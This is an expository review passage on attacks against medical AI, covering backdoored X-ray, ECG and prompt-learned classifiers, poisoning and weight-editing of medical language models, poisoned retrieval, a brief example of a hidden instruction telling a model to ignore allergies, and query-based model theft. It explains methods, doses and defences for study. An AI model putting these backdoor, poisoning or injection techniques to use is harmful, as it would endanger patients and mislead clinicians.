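The table gives the attack success rates. Success rose consistently with the share of data that malicious clients poisoned but not with the number of malicious clients, although Chang and colleagues write that it rose consistently with both. In the first column, success was lowest with the most malicious clients. The differences may be noise, as clean accuracy also varied between 60.3% and 71.1% without a clear pattern.

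Federated training seems to have weakened the attack. When fifty clients each poisoned 10% of their data, the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, that is about 5% of the total, and poisoning 5% of the data in central training gave a success rate of 97.7%. The team gives no rate for an unpoisoned federated network, so some of the 17.0% may be ordinary error.

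A single malicious hospital would be a more realistic attacker than 20, but Chang and colleagues did not test one. If all 100 clients in their set-up had equal amounts of data, one hospital would contribute 1% of the training on average. If it poisoned 40% of its records, poisoned records would make up 0.4% of the total. In central training, even 1% achieved nothing with the shorter trigger, so the attack would probably fail. The hospital might do better by exaggerating its update before sending it, but it would then need to control the training software as well as the records. In a consortium of five hospitals, one malicious member would be 20% of the clients, so the first row of the table would be a better guide.

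Studies in this field often assume unrealistic numbers of attackers. In *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues (2022) examined 48 papers and found at least one doubtful assumption or evaluation flaw in each. The share of malicious clients was one of three assumptions that repeatedly limited how well the attacks would apply outside the laboratory. They also cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that federated learning resisted several published attacks under practical conditions even without a defence. Wainakh and colleagues do not dismiss the risk. Collusion among 20 hospitals is hard to imagine, but a software supplier serving 20 hospitals could give one attacker the same reach.

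### Backdoors in a learned prompt

Many developers now start from a medical foundation model, a large network that has been trained on pairs of images and texts and can be adapted to many tasks. The model turns an image into a list of numbers and a phrase such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia" into another. To classify an X-ray, it picks the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the image's. The wording of the phrase affects accuracy, so developers often replace part of it with a short run of adjustable values, called a learned prompt. They train only the prompt and leave the model unchanged. This takes very few images, and the finished prompt is small enough to share online.

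In 2024, Hanif and colleagues showed with an attack called BAPLe that the prompt alone can hold a backdoor. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, reproduced the attack on four foundation models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The attacker trains the prompt $p$ and a faint noise pattern $\delta$ together:

$$\min_{p,\,\delta} \; \sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;p),\,y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(B(x);p),\,y_t\big)$$

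Here $f$ is the frozen model with the prompt added, $B(x)$ is the image with the noise and a 24×24 patch in the bottom-left corner, and $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen label. The noise changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. This experiment optimises the trigger, whereas most of those above fix it in advance.

Khan and colleagues used 32 training images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or about three images in a task with two classes. This small number is less alarming because the attacker runs the training and doesn't have to hide the poisoned images from anyone. They imagine the attacker as either a dishonest company that trains prompts for hospitals or someone who uploads a backdoored prompt to a public repository.

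Attack success ranged from 82.0% to 100% over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and was above 95% in ten of them. Clean accuracy was usually at most about three percentage points lower than with an unpoisoned prompt, and sometimes higher. The clearest exception was MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, whose clean accuracy on the MIMIC X-rays dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital that tested this prompt before using it might well reject it. FIBA's success rate here was much lower, between 17.4% and 72.9%, in results that Khan and colleagues took from the original BAPLe study. This was not a very fair test of FIBA, because its trigger is fixed in advance and the image network could not adjust to it.

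A backdoored prompt can also work on a model other than the one it was trained on. Attacks trained on MedCLIP were nearly as effective on BiomedCLIP as an attack made for it directly, with a gap of less than 10 percentage points. Attacks trained on BiomedCLIP were considerably weaker on MedCLIP.

Khan and colleagues repair a suspect prompt by training a new one on a small set of clean images and pushing it away from the old one. Attack success fell to between 5.1% and 66.6%, and clean accuracy mostly held or improved. The backdoor may not explain all the remaining successes, because an inaccurate model also puts some images in the attacker's class by mistake. A hospital with enough clean images to repair a prompt could instead discard the suspect one and train its own. When the researchers trained a prompt without using the old one, the improvement in clean accuracy disappeared. A hospital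 would also want to know whether the attacker's noise still worked on a prompt trained this way.

The table compares the main backdoor results. The federated row is for 30 malicious clients that each poisoned 40% of their data.

| Experiment | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Rate without a backdoor | Clean performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues, 14 conditions on X-rays | 40% | 99.9% | up to 57.4% | AUROC 0.846, 0.851 |
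| Tamang, pneumonia on small X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 2.9% | 86.6%, 86.9% |
| Chang and colleagues, ECGs | 5% | 97.7% | not given | 85.1%, 83.1% |
| Chang and colleagues, federated ECGs | about 12% | 65.4% | not given | 70.2%, 66.4% |
| Khan and colleagues, MedCLIP on COVID-19 X-rays | 5% | 99.6% | not given | 82.2%, 81.3% |
| Khan and colleagues, QuiltNet on digestive tissue | 5% | 82.0% | not given | 90.6%, 90.3% |

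### Finding the poisoned images

Accuracy on clean images is of little use for detecting a backdoor, so defenders examine the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes when it processes an image. Poisoned images get the same label as genuine ones, but the network classifies them by the trigger, so their activations tend to differ. Two well-known defences use this difference. Both need the trained network and the full training set, which a developer has but a hospital buying the product usually doesn't.

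The method of spectral signatures examines one label at a time. It averages the activations of all images with that label, finds the direction in which they vary the most, and scores each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the image's list of activations, $\bar{a}$ is the average and $v$ is the direction. If the trigger is the biggest difference among the images, the poisoned ones get the highest scores.

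Activation clustering divides the images with each label into two groups by the similarity of their activations and treats the smaller group as suspect. Because this produces two groups even from clean data, Tamang flagged the smaller group only if it held at most 35% of the images with that label. He then combined clustering with the spectral method by averaging each image's spectral rank within its label and its cluster flag (1 or 0). He tested all three methods on PneumoniaMNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs in ten classes, with five training runs at each setting.

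| Dataset and share poisoned | Attack success rate | Spectral signatures (AUROC) | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
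| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering found nearly every poisoned image and raised no false alarms in five runs on clean data. Most of the combined score's advantage over spectral signatures alone comes from the way Tamang ranked the images. All the poisoned images were labelled normal, but he ranked images within each label, so the top 5% of the clean pneumonia images looked as suspicious as the top 5% of those labelled normal. Under that ranking, a perfect spectral score could reach an AUROC of at most 0.986 with 1% poison and 0.941 with 5%, almost exactly what he measured. The spectral method had evidently already separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with the same label.

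Tamang also tried flagging only the images that both clustering and spectral scores picked out. In one run with 235 poisoned images, this rule caught 145, while clustering alone caught all 235. The rule accepts only the top tenth of each label's spectral scores, so it could flag at most 145 of the 1,449 images labelled normal. Deleting only the flagged images would leave 90 poisoned images in the training set, and about 47 had been enough for an attack success rate of 98.9%.

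Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, even though the backdoor worked almost perfectly. Each class originally held 10% of the photographs, so the poison made up half of the class it was added to. That is above the 35% limit, which probably explains why clustering flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula suggests that when half the images are poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it. In the X-ray test with 10% of the whole set poisoned, the poison made up 28% of the class, so the poisoned images would lie about 2.6 times as far from the average as the clean ones.

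This matters for rare diseases. If a label covers a share $q$ of the dataset and the attacker adds poison equal to a share $p$, the poisoned fraction of that label is $p/(q+p)$, which passes 35% once $p$ is more than about 0.54 times $q$. For a condition found in 5% of X-rays, an attacker who wanted false positives could escape this version of clustering by adding poison equal to about 2.7% of the dataset. An attacker who wanted the network to miss diseases would usually have to hide the poison among the normal scans. These are more numerous, so the same amount of poison would be a smaller share of them and easier to catch.

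False alarms were also unpredictable. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 photographs in three of five runs, but 1,731 (3.5%) and 1,499 (3.0%) in the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference. Someone using the tool could not tell from such a result alone whether the data were poisoned.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest checking a deployed network with Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. In their example, the coloured area moved from the lungs to the centre of the chest when they added the trigger there. A radiologist might notice this shift, but the team did not study triggers placed where a disease could plausibly appear. The method would also help little against FIBA, whose trigger has no particular location.

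Prompt backdoors may be harder to find. When Khan and colleagues plotted the image features of triggered scans, the features shifted but did not form a single cluster, probably because part of the backdoor lies in the text prompt. They suggest that defences based on clustering these features may be less effective against prompt backdoors, though they did not test one.

### Labels, image processing and repeat patients

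In all the X-ray backdoor experiments, the attacker chose the labels. Someone who prepares a dataset or trains a prompt could do this easily, but someone who can only contribute images could not. In the Stanford collection, where a program took the labels from radiologists' reports, an outsider would also have to falsify the report or alter the label file after the program had run. Otherwise they could use only clean-label poisoning. Cinà and colleagues list clean-label backdoors for everyday images, including one whose trigger is an invisible wave pattern, but these put the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's class. The high success rates on medical images therefore can't be assumed for an attacker who doesn't control the labels.

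The trigger also has to still work after any processing the image goes through before it reaches the network. Nwadike and colleagues assume that the attacker need not know how the developer will process the images, but they do not test any processing designed to disturb the trigger. Shrinking an X-ray from 1,024 to 224 pixels across would reduce a 3×3 square to less than one pixel. The network might still learn the faint dot that remained if the developer shrank the training images in the same way, but the dot could look different if a hospital used different software. ECG software often filters out unwanted frequencies, which could also distort a cosine wave used as a trigger.

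Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether routine image processing weakens a noise trigger, although they meant to test defences. Blurring the triggered images reduced attack success from at least 82.0% to between 51.8% and 91.4%, depending on the model and dataset. Heavy JPEG compression reduced it to between 45.3% and 88.4%, but also lowered BiomedCLIP's clean accuracy on COVID-19 X-rays by about 10 percentage points. Routine processing might therefore weaken such a trigger, but a hospital could not rely on it. An attacker who expected blurring could also include it when optimising the noise.

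Several datasets contain more than one record per patient. Nwadike and colleagues used an average of 3.6 X-rays per patient and do not report keeping each patient's images together when they divided the data. If the same person appears in both the training and test sets, the network may recognise familiar anatomy and seem more accurate than it would be on new patients. This probably has little effect on attack success, since the black square is the same on every patient. It could inflate the clean AUROC, but it would do so with or without the backdoor, so the comparison between 0.846 and 0.851 is still reasonably fair. Clean-label attacks aimed at a single scan would be affected more, because another correctly labelled image of the same patient in the training set could counteract the poison.

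## Training experiments with medical language models

An X-ray classifier learns from images that a hospital or research team has collected. A language model, which generates text and can answer clinical questions, learns mostly from text that strangers posted online, so an attacker may be able to reach its training data by publishing something there. In 2025, two teams reported that a small amount of planted text can change such a model. One team planted medical misinformation and the other planted nonsense that appears only after a trigger, so their figures are not directly comparable.

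### How text reaches a language model

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program takes a passage of text and adjusts the weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. For a passage of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The words in the training text serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label them. But if an article states a dose ten times the safe dose of a drug, the model gets the lowest loss on that article by predicting the wrong dose.

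Under the common Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need nearly 1,500 years to read them all. Developers can filter the text automatically, but a filter for spam or abuse would probably miss a fluent article that gives a wrong dose.

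The Pile, a popular public training set, combines 22 collections, from patents to film subtitles. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* classifies seven of them as vulnerable to planted misinformation, including two web crawls. It classifies Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove most vandalism, but this may understate the risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker who timed their edits well could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, another common training set.

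After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on sets of example questions and answers, which are small enough for people to check. The medical set MedQuad has 16,407 pairs, which one person could read in about seven working weeks at a minute per pair. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (2025), a tutorial for health care, advises developers to remove any example with harmful content. But developers often buy examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could be among them.

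*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes how many clinical teams start from a shared model because pretraining is so expensive. Their models then inherit whatever the shared model learned from its training text.

### False medical articles in the training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who publishes false medical articles before a developer collects text from the web. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics. The team attacked some topics and left others as controls. A commercial chatbot wrote 5,000 false articles for each attacked topic. Generating 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens, cost less than $100.

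The team then trained its own models from scratch. The first seven each had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean text, and for the other six the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text with false articles. These are large doses. If each poisoned model used one set of 50,000 articles, it would have trained on every article about five times at 0.5% and ten times at 1%.

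Alber and colleagues' main result comes from a larger model with 4 billion weights, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. Its harmful output increased significantly when false text replaced 0.001% of those tokens, the smallest share at which they found such an increase. This share is about 1.05 million tokens, or 1,750 articles of average length, which would have cost less than $4 to generate at the same price.

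To measure harm, the team gave each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could harm a patient. A "significant" increase in harm is one that is unlikely to be due to chance, even if most passages are still harmless. If reviewers read 300 passages from each of two models and found about a fifth of them harmful, a difference of about five percentage points would be significant in a one-sided test.

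The researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves, which were small and had not been fine-tuned to answer questions, so a commercial chatbot might be more or less vulnerable. NYU Langone, where the lead researcher works, incorrectly describes the team as injecting misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2".

The team also tried three ways to repair a poisoned model. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on MedQuad. None significantly reduced harmful output. Alber and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence against the first two methods, because a model without instruction training may not make good use of an instruction or an abstract. The abstract test was also small, since its searches returned only nine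 different abstracts.

### Why the medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Five were medical, including 1,273 MedQA questions from medical licensing exams and 4,183 MedMCQA questions from Indian entrance exams. The other two tested general language ability.

There are several likely reasons why the medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Exam questions cover all of medicine, so few of them concern the attacked topics. Most are multiple choice, and a model can rank the right option first but still write something false when it generates free text. Two of the medical sets have fewer than 300 questions each, too few to detect a change of a few percentage points.

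The models may also have been so poor at medicine that poisoning could not lower their scores. Souly and colleagues tested a clean model with 6.9 billion weights, larger than any of Alber and colleagues' models, on two difficult general benchmarks with mostly four options per question. It answered 33% of the questions correctly on one and 23% on the other, where guessing would give about 25%. If the smaller medical models were also close to guessing on licensing questions, an unchanged score is very weak evidence that they were safe.

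### The knowledge-graph filter

Because the repairs had failed, Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks a model's output. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into simple three-part claims, such as "aspirin", "may treat" and "headache". The filter then looks for a close match to each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such claims taken from medical literature. If a claim has no match, the filter marks the passage as harmful. Negative claims need a further step. To check the true claim "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the filter looks up the opposite claim, finds that the graph doesn't contain it, and reverses the result.

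The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These two figures give the reported F1 of 85.7%. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, and only one mix of passages fits all these figures. In round numbers, for every 1,000 passages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless | 161 | 124 | 285 |

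The filter therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. These false alarms barely affect the F1 score because most of the test passages were harmful. Harmful answers would presumably be much rarer in a working chatbot. If they made up 5% of answers, the filter would flag 46 of the 50 harmful answers in every 1,000, along with about 537 of the 950 harmless ones. Clinicians would probably soon ignore such warnings. NYU Langone quotes the lead researcher as saying the filter could provide "robust protection", but this seems optimistic unless the team can greatly reduce the false alarms.

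Some of the filter's mistakes occur because a true claim can be missing from the graph, and others come from GPT-4's extraction of claims. In a separate test with manual extraction, accuracy was higher, at 85.5%. That test appears to have had a different mix of passages, about half of them harmful. The filter flagged about 22% of the harmless ones.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger keyword and a long run of random word fragments. The aim was a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after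 the keyword.

They measured gibberish by perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss above averaged over the model's output. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so random text scores much higher than fluent text. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed in all of them with 100 documents.

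The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens each on average, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per weight, the same documents were a much smaller share of the text for the larger models:

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned share, from 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
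| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. If anything, the smallest model responded least to 250 poisoned documents. Charts published by Anthropic show that the two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125, so 100 may have been only slightly too few.

To check that the result was not limited to backdoors that produce gibberish, the team took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, not on their share of the training text.

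Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English almost removed it. Those fine-tuning examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer can't write such examples for medicine without knowing which medical claim an attacker has planted. Alber and colleagues' fine-tuning on general medical questions, which was closer to that situation, did not significantly reduce harm.

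The risk also depends on the planted behaviour. A clinician would notice at once if a chatbot wrote gibberish, but could miss a wrong dose in a fluent answer. Souly and colleagues did not test false medical claims or any model above 13 billion weights, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

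| | Alber and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | False medical claims, no trigger | Gibberish after a trigger |
| What they varied | Share of training tokens | Number of documents, model size and amount of clean text |
| Measure | Reviewers' judgements of harm | Perplexity |
| Smallest effective dose | 0.001% of tokens, about 1,750 articles | 250 documents |
| Poisoned tokens at that dose | about 1.05 million | 420,000 |

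These results are compatible. Alber and colleagues reported their dose as a share, but they did not vary the amount of clean text while keeping the number of false articles fixed. Their 0.001% could therefore reflect a fixed number of articles just as well as a fixed share.

There is still a reason to expect false claims to behave differently from triggers. Suppose the training text has $F$ passages that make a false claim about a drug and $T$ passages that state the truth in similar words. The loss is lowest when the model gives the false version a probability of about

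$$p = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

With 250 false passages and 1,000 true ones, $p$ is 20%. If the developer doubles the training set and the number of true passages also doubles, $p$ drops to 11%. No true passages contain a made-up keyword, so $T$ is zero and $p$ stays at 100% however much clean text the developer adds. The attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the association. The same reasoning applies to the mislabelled X-rays in the previous section, where false labels without a trigger only shifted the network's probabilities.

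On this argument, the effect of a false claim depends on its share of the text about that specific question, not its share of the whole training set, so an attacker would do best with an obscure claim. In The Pile, depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest of the topics Alber and colleagues studied. The argument is simplified, because models also generalise from related text. A direct test would be to plant the same false articles about one drug in training sets of several sizes, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

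An attack on a commercial model would need far more poisoned articles if success depends on their share of the training data rather than their number. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, or about 167,000 articles. If only the number matters, about 1,750 articles would still be enough. Even the larger set would cost only about $330 to generate at Alber and colleagues' price, so an attacker could easily afford it. Anthropic argues that getting the documents into the training set at all is harder.

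### Poisoned fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that it had little effect. The curve they fitted to the results was

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

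where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. To reach a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 34 out of 100,000. The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, since Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. In a separate test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 examples to exceed 80%, again with little effect from the amount of clean data.

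A careful developer might not notice the damage from poisoning. In one comparison, the original Llama model answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly. Its score fell to 50% after fine-tuning on clean data and to 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned model scored higher than the clean one possibly because its training examples were more varied.

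The order of the data mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate to nearly zero. A hospital that fine-tunes a suspect model on its own clean data might therefore remove a backdoor by accident, but it couldn't count on this. These experiments establish how few examples a trigger needs, but none of them planted a medical error, so they don't show how few would make a model recommend the wrong drug.

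### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who controls the model file does not need to poison the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, note that research groups commonly download a model from a public repository, fine-tune it and upload the result for others. An attacker could edit the weights before uploading.

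The attack relies on the way one type of layer seems to store facts. The layer multiplies a list of numbers $k$, which represents a subject such as insulin, by a matrix of weights $W$ to get another list, which represents what the model associates with it. The attacker finds a list $v^{*}$ that would make the model state the false fact, then changes $W$ so that $k$ leads to $v^{*}$. The simplest change that does this is

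$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^{*}$. If another subject's list is at right angles to $k$, the added term gives zero and the model's answer stays the same. This is why an edit can change one fact and leave most others unchanged.

Han and colleagues planted 1,025 false biomedical facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The false statements became much more probable and the true ones less probable, even when the team reworded the question. After they edited one model to say that nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, it repeated the claim in other contexts. The model's perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general language test would not have revealed the edit.

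The attack was less consistent on exam questions. The team wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited Llama-3 8B accordingly. The edited model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original model, though not necessarily with the answer the attacker wanted.

Han and colleagues found that editing a model directly worked better than fine-tuning it on false statements by every measure they used, including how well the false fact carried over to related questions and how little it affected unrelated ones. They treat fine-tuning as an approximation of data poisoning, but it is a loose one, because an attacker who publishes articles on the web doesn't control the training that follows. The false facts also persisted through a conversation on other subjects, which is unsurprising because a conversation doesn't change the weights.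 A tougher test would be to fine-tune the model on a hospital's own records and check whether the false facts survive.

This attack requires more access than planting articles, but it is easier to prevent. If the original developer publishes a fingerprint of the model file, a hospital can check that its copy is unaltered. The check does not work for a version that another group has legitimately fine-tuned, because fine-tuning also changes the weights.

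### Poisoned retrieval

Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents when it receives a question and gives them to the language model with the question. An attacker who can add false documents to the database can change the answers without changing the model's training or weights. This attack is active, but it is not data poisoning because the documents are not training data.

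Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked systems that receive a scan, find similar scans in a database and pass the reports on those scans to the model. They assumed only that the attacker had a sample of similar data, whereas many earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the user's question in advance. They sorted the sample into 40 groups of similar images and made one poisoned entry for each group, which kept the poison below 1% of the database. They altered each entry's image by at most 16 steps out of 255 to bring it closer to the centre of its group, so that the system would retrieve it for many patients.

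Each altered image came with a false report. Obvious errors worked poorly because the model tended to correct them using its medical knowledge. The team therefore made changes that a doctor could find plausible, such as describing an acute finding as chronic or recommending a follow-up scan in six months instead of an urgent one.

The table shows the share of true-or-false questions about chest X-rays that GPT-4o answered correctly. The clean figures are averages over several retrieval programs, while the poisoned figures come from a single one, so small differences between them may not mean much.

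| X-ray collection | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Poisoned retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU-XRay | 67.4% | 89.6% | 77.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 24.0% | 37.8% | 36.8% |

On IU-XRay, the attack's 40 entries removed about half the benefit of retrieval, but the model was still more accurate than without retrieval. On MIMIC-CXR, the attack made almost no difference. The MIMIC-CXR scores are hard to interpret because guessing on true-or-false questions should give about 50%, and refusals or answers in the wrong format may have counted as errors.

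A false document in a database can affect answers as soon as the system retrieves it, whereas a false web article affects a model's weights only after a developer trains on it. The database is also much easier to repair than the model, which may need retraining to remove a false claim. If the system records which documents it used for each answer, a hospital can trace a wrong answer to its source, delete the entry and review the other patients it affected.

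Retrieved text can also contain instructions, such as a hidden line in a clinical note that tells the model to ignore a patient's allergies. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) describes this risk, known as indirect prompt injection, as often more pressing than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. This is plausible because the attacker needs only one document to reach the model at the right moment. Checking where documents come from would help against both false reports and hidden instructions, but a fact-checking filter like Alber and colleagues' might miss an instruction because it contains no medical claim to check.

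## Query experiments: copying a proprietary medical model from its answers

An attacker with only a customer's account can try to copy a medical model by collecting its answers. Unlike planting false documents, this does not change the answers the model gives. If the model is a simple formula, the answers can reveal it exactly. Copies of the deep networks that read scans have been clearly less accurate than the originals, although one team reports a copy that outperforms two radiologists.

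### Solving a risk score exactly

Many clinical risk scores are logistic models. A logistic model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability $p$. Turned around, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

so every exact probability gives the attacker one linear equation. There are $d+1$ unknowns, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to find them all.

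Suppose a score has two inputs, where $x_1$ is the patient's age in decades above 50 and $x_2$ is their systolic blood pressure above 120, in steps of 10. The attacker makes up three patients:

| Patient | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, pressure 120 | 0, 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | $b=-2.0$ |
| Aged 60, pressure 120 | 1, 0 | 0.2315 | −1.2 | $w_1=0.8$ |
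| Aged 50, pressure 130 | 0, 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | $w_2=0.5$ |

The attacker can now calculate the score for anyone. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 140 has a sum of −2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 0.6, which gives a risk of 64.6%. But if the third patient queried had been 70 with a pressure of 120, all three would have had the same pressure and $w_2$ would still be unknown.

Rounding the answers doesn't help the owner much. If the score returned whole percentages (12%, 23% and 18%), the attacker would calculate a risk of 62.9% for the same 70-year-old instead of 64.6%, and a few more queries would shrink the error.

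Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic models on six public or artificial datasets and copied each one with $d+1$ queries, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the model. The copies gave the same classification as the originals on every case tested. Two of the datasets were medical. The diabetes model had 8 inputs and took 9 queries to copy, and the breast cancer model had 10 inputs and took 11. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, so a score based on a million patients takes no more queries to copy than one based on a hundred patients with the same number of inputs.

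### From equations to a thief model

The same team copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights. Its equations are not linear, so the researchers trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the original's answers. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

This approach doesn't scale to the networks that read scans. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so at the same five queries per weight, an attacker would need about 125 million queries. At SmartChest's two seconds per image, that would take roughly eight years. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that the attacker must also know the network's architecture. Even unlimited answers would not identify every weight, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. An attacker who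 needs the weights might do better with a side channel, such as the processor's timing.

Most thieves could manage without the weights. They can train a thief model on the victim's answers as if they were a doctor's labels. The usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x_i)\,\log q_k(x_i;\theta)$$

where $B$ is the number of queries, $K$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$, and $q_k$ is the thief's. The loss is lowest when the thief gives the same probabilities as the victim.

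If the victim returns only a hard label, $p_k$ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. Suppose the victim assigns an ultrasound image probabilities of 70% benign, 25% malignant and 5% normal. The thief model can learn from these probabilities that the image looks somewhat like cancer. If it receives only the label "benign", training pushes it towards 100% benign for this image, and it has to learn what cancer looks like from other images.

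### Retinal images and everyday photographs

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) included an early medical test of this method. The victim model graded photographs of the retina on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels. The attacker had no retinal images and did not know what the five classes meant. The attacker sent the model 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, and received its probability for every class.

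The victim was 58.1% accurate on the test images and the thief 47.7%, or 82% as accurate. That ratio somewhat overstates the thief's success, because the test set had 200 images of each of the five grades, so guessing would score 20%. The thief recovered about 73% of the victim's advantage over guessing, which is still surprising for a network that had never seen a retina with a doctor's label. A victim model has to give some answer even to a picture of a dog, and its probabilities presumably still depend on the colours and textures it uses to grade retinas.

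When the attacker queried with the victim model's own training images, the copied model scored 54.3%. Choosing each new query based on earlier answers helped little on retinal images and sometimes made the results worse. Orekondy and colleagues explain that the victim model assigned high confidence to its predictions for every image, so its answers provided little information for choosing the next query.

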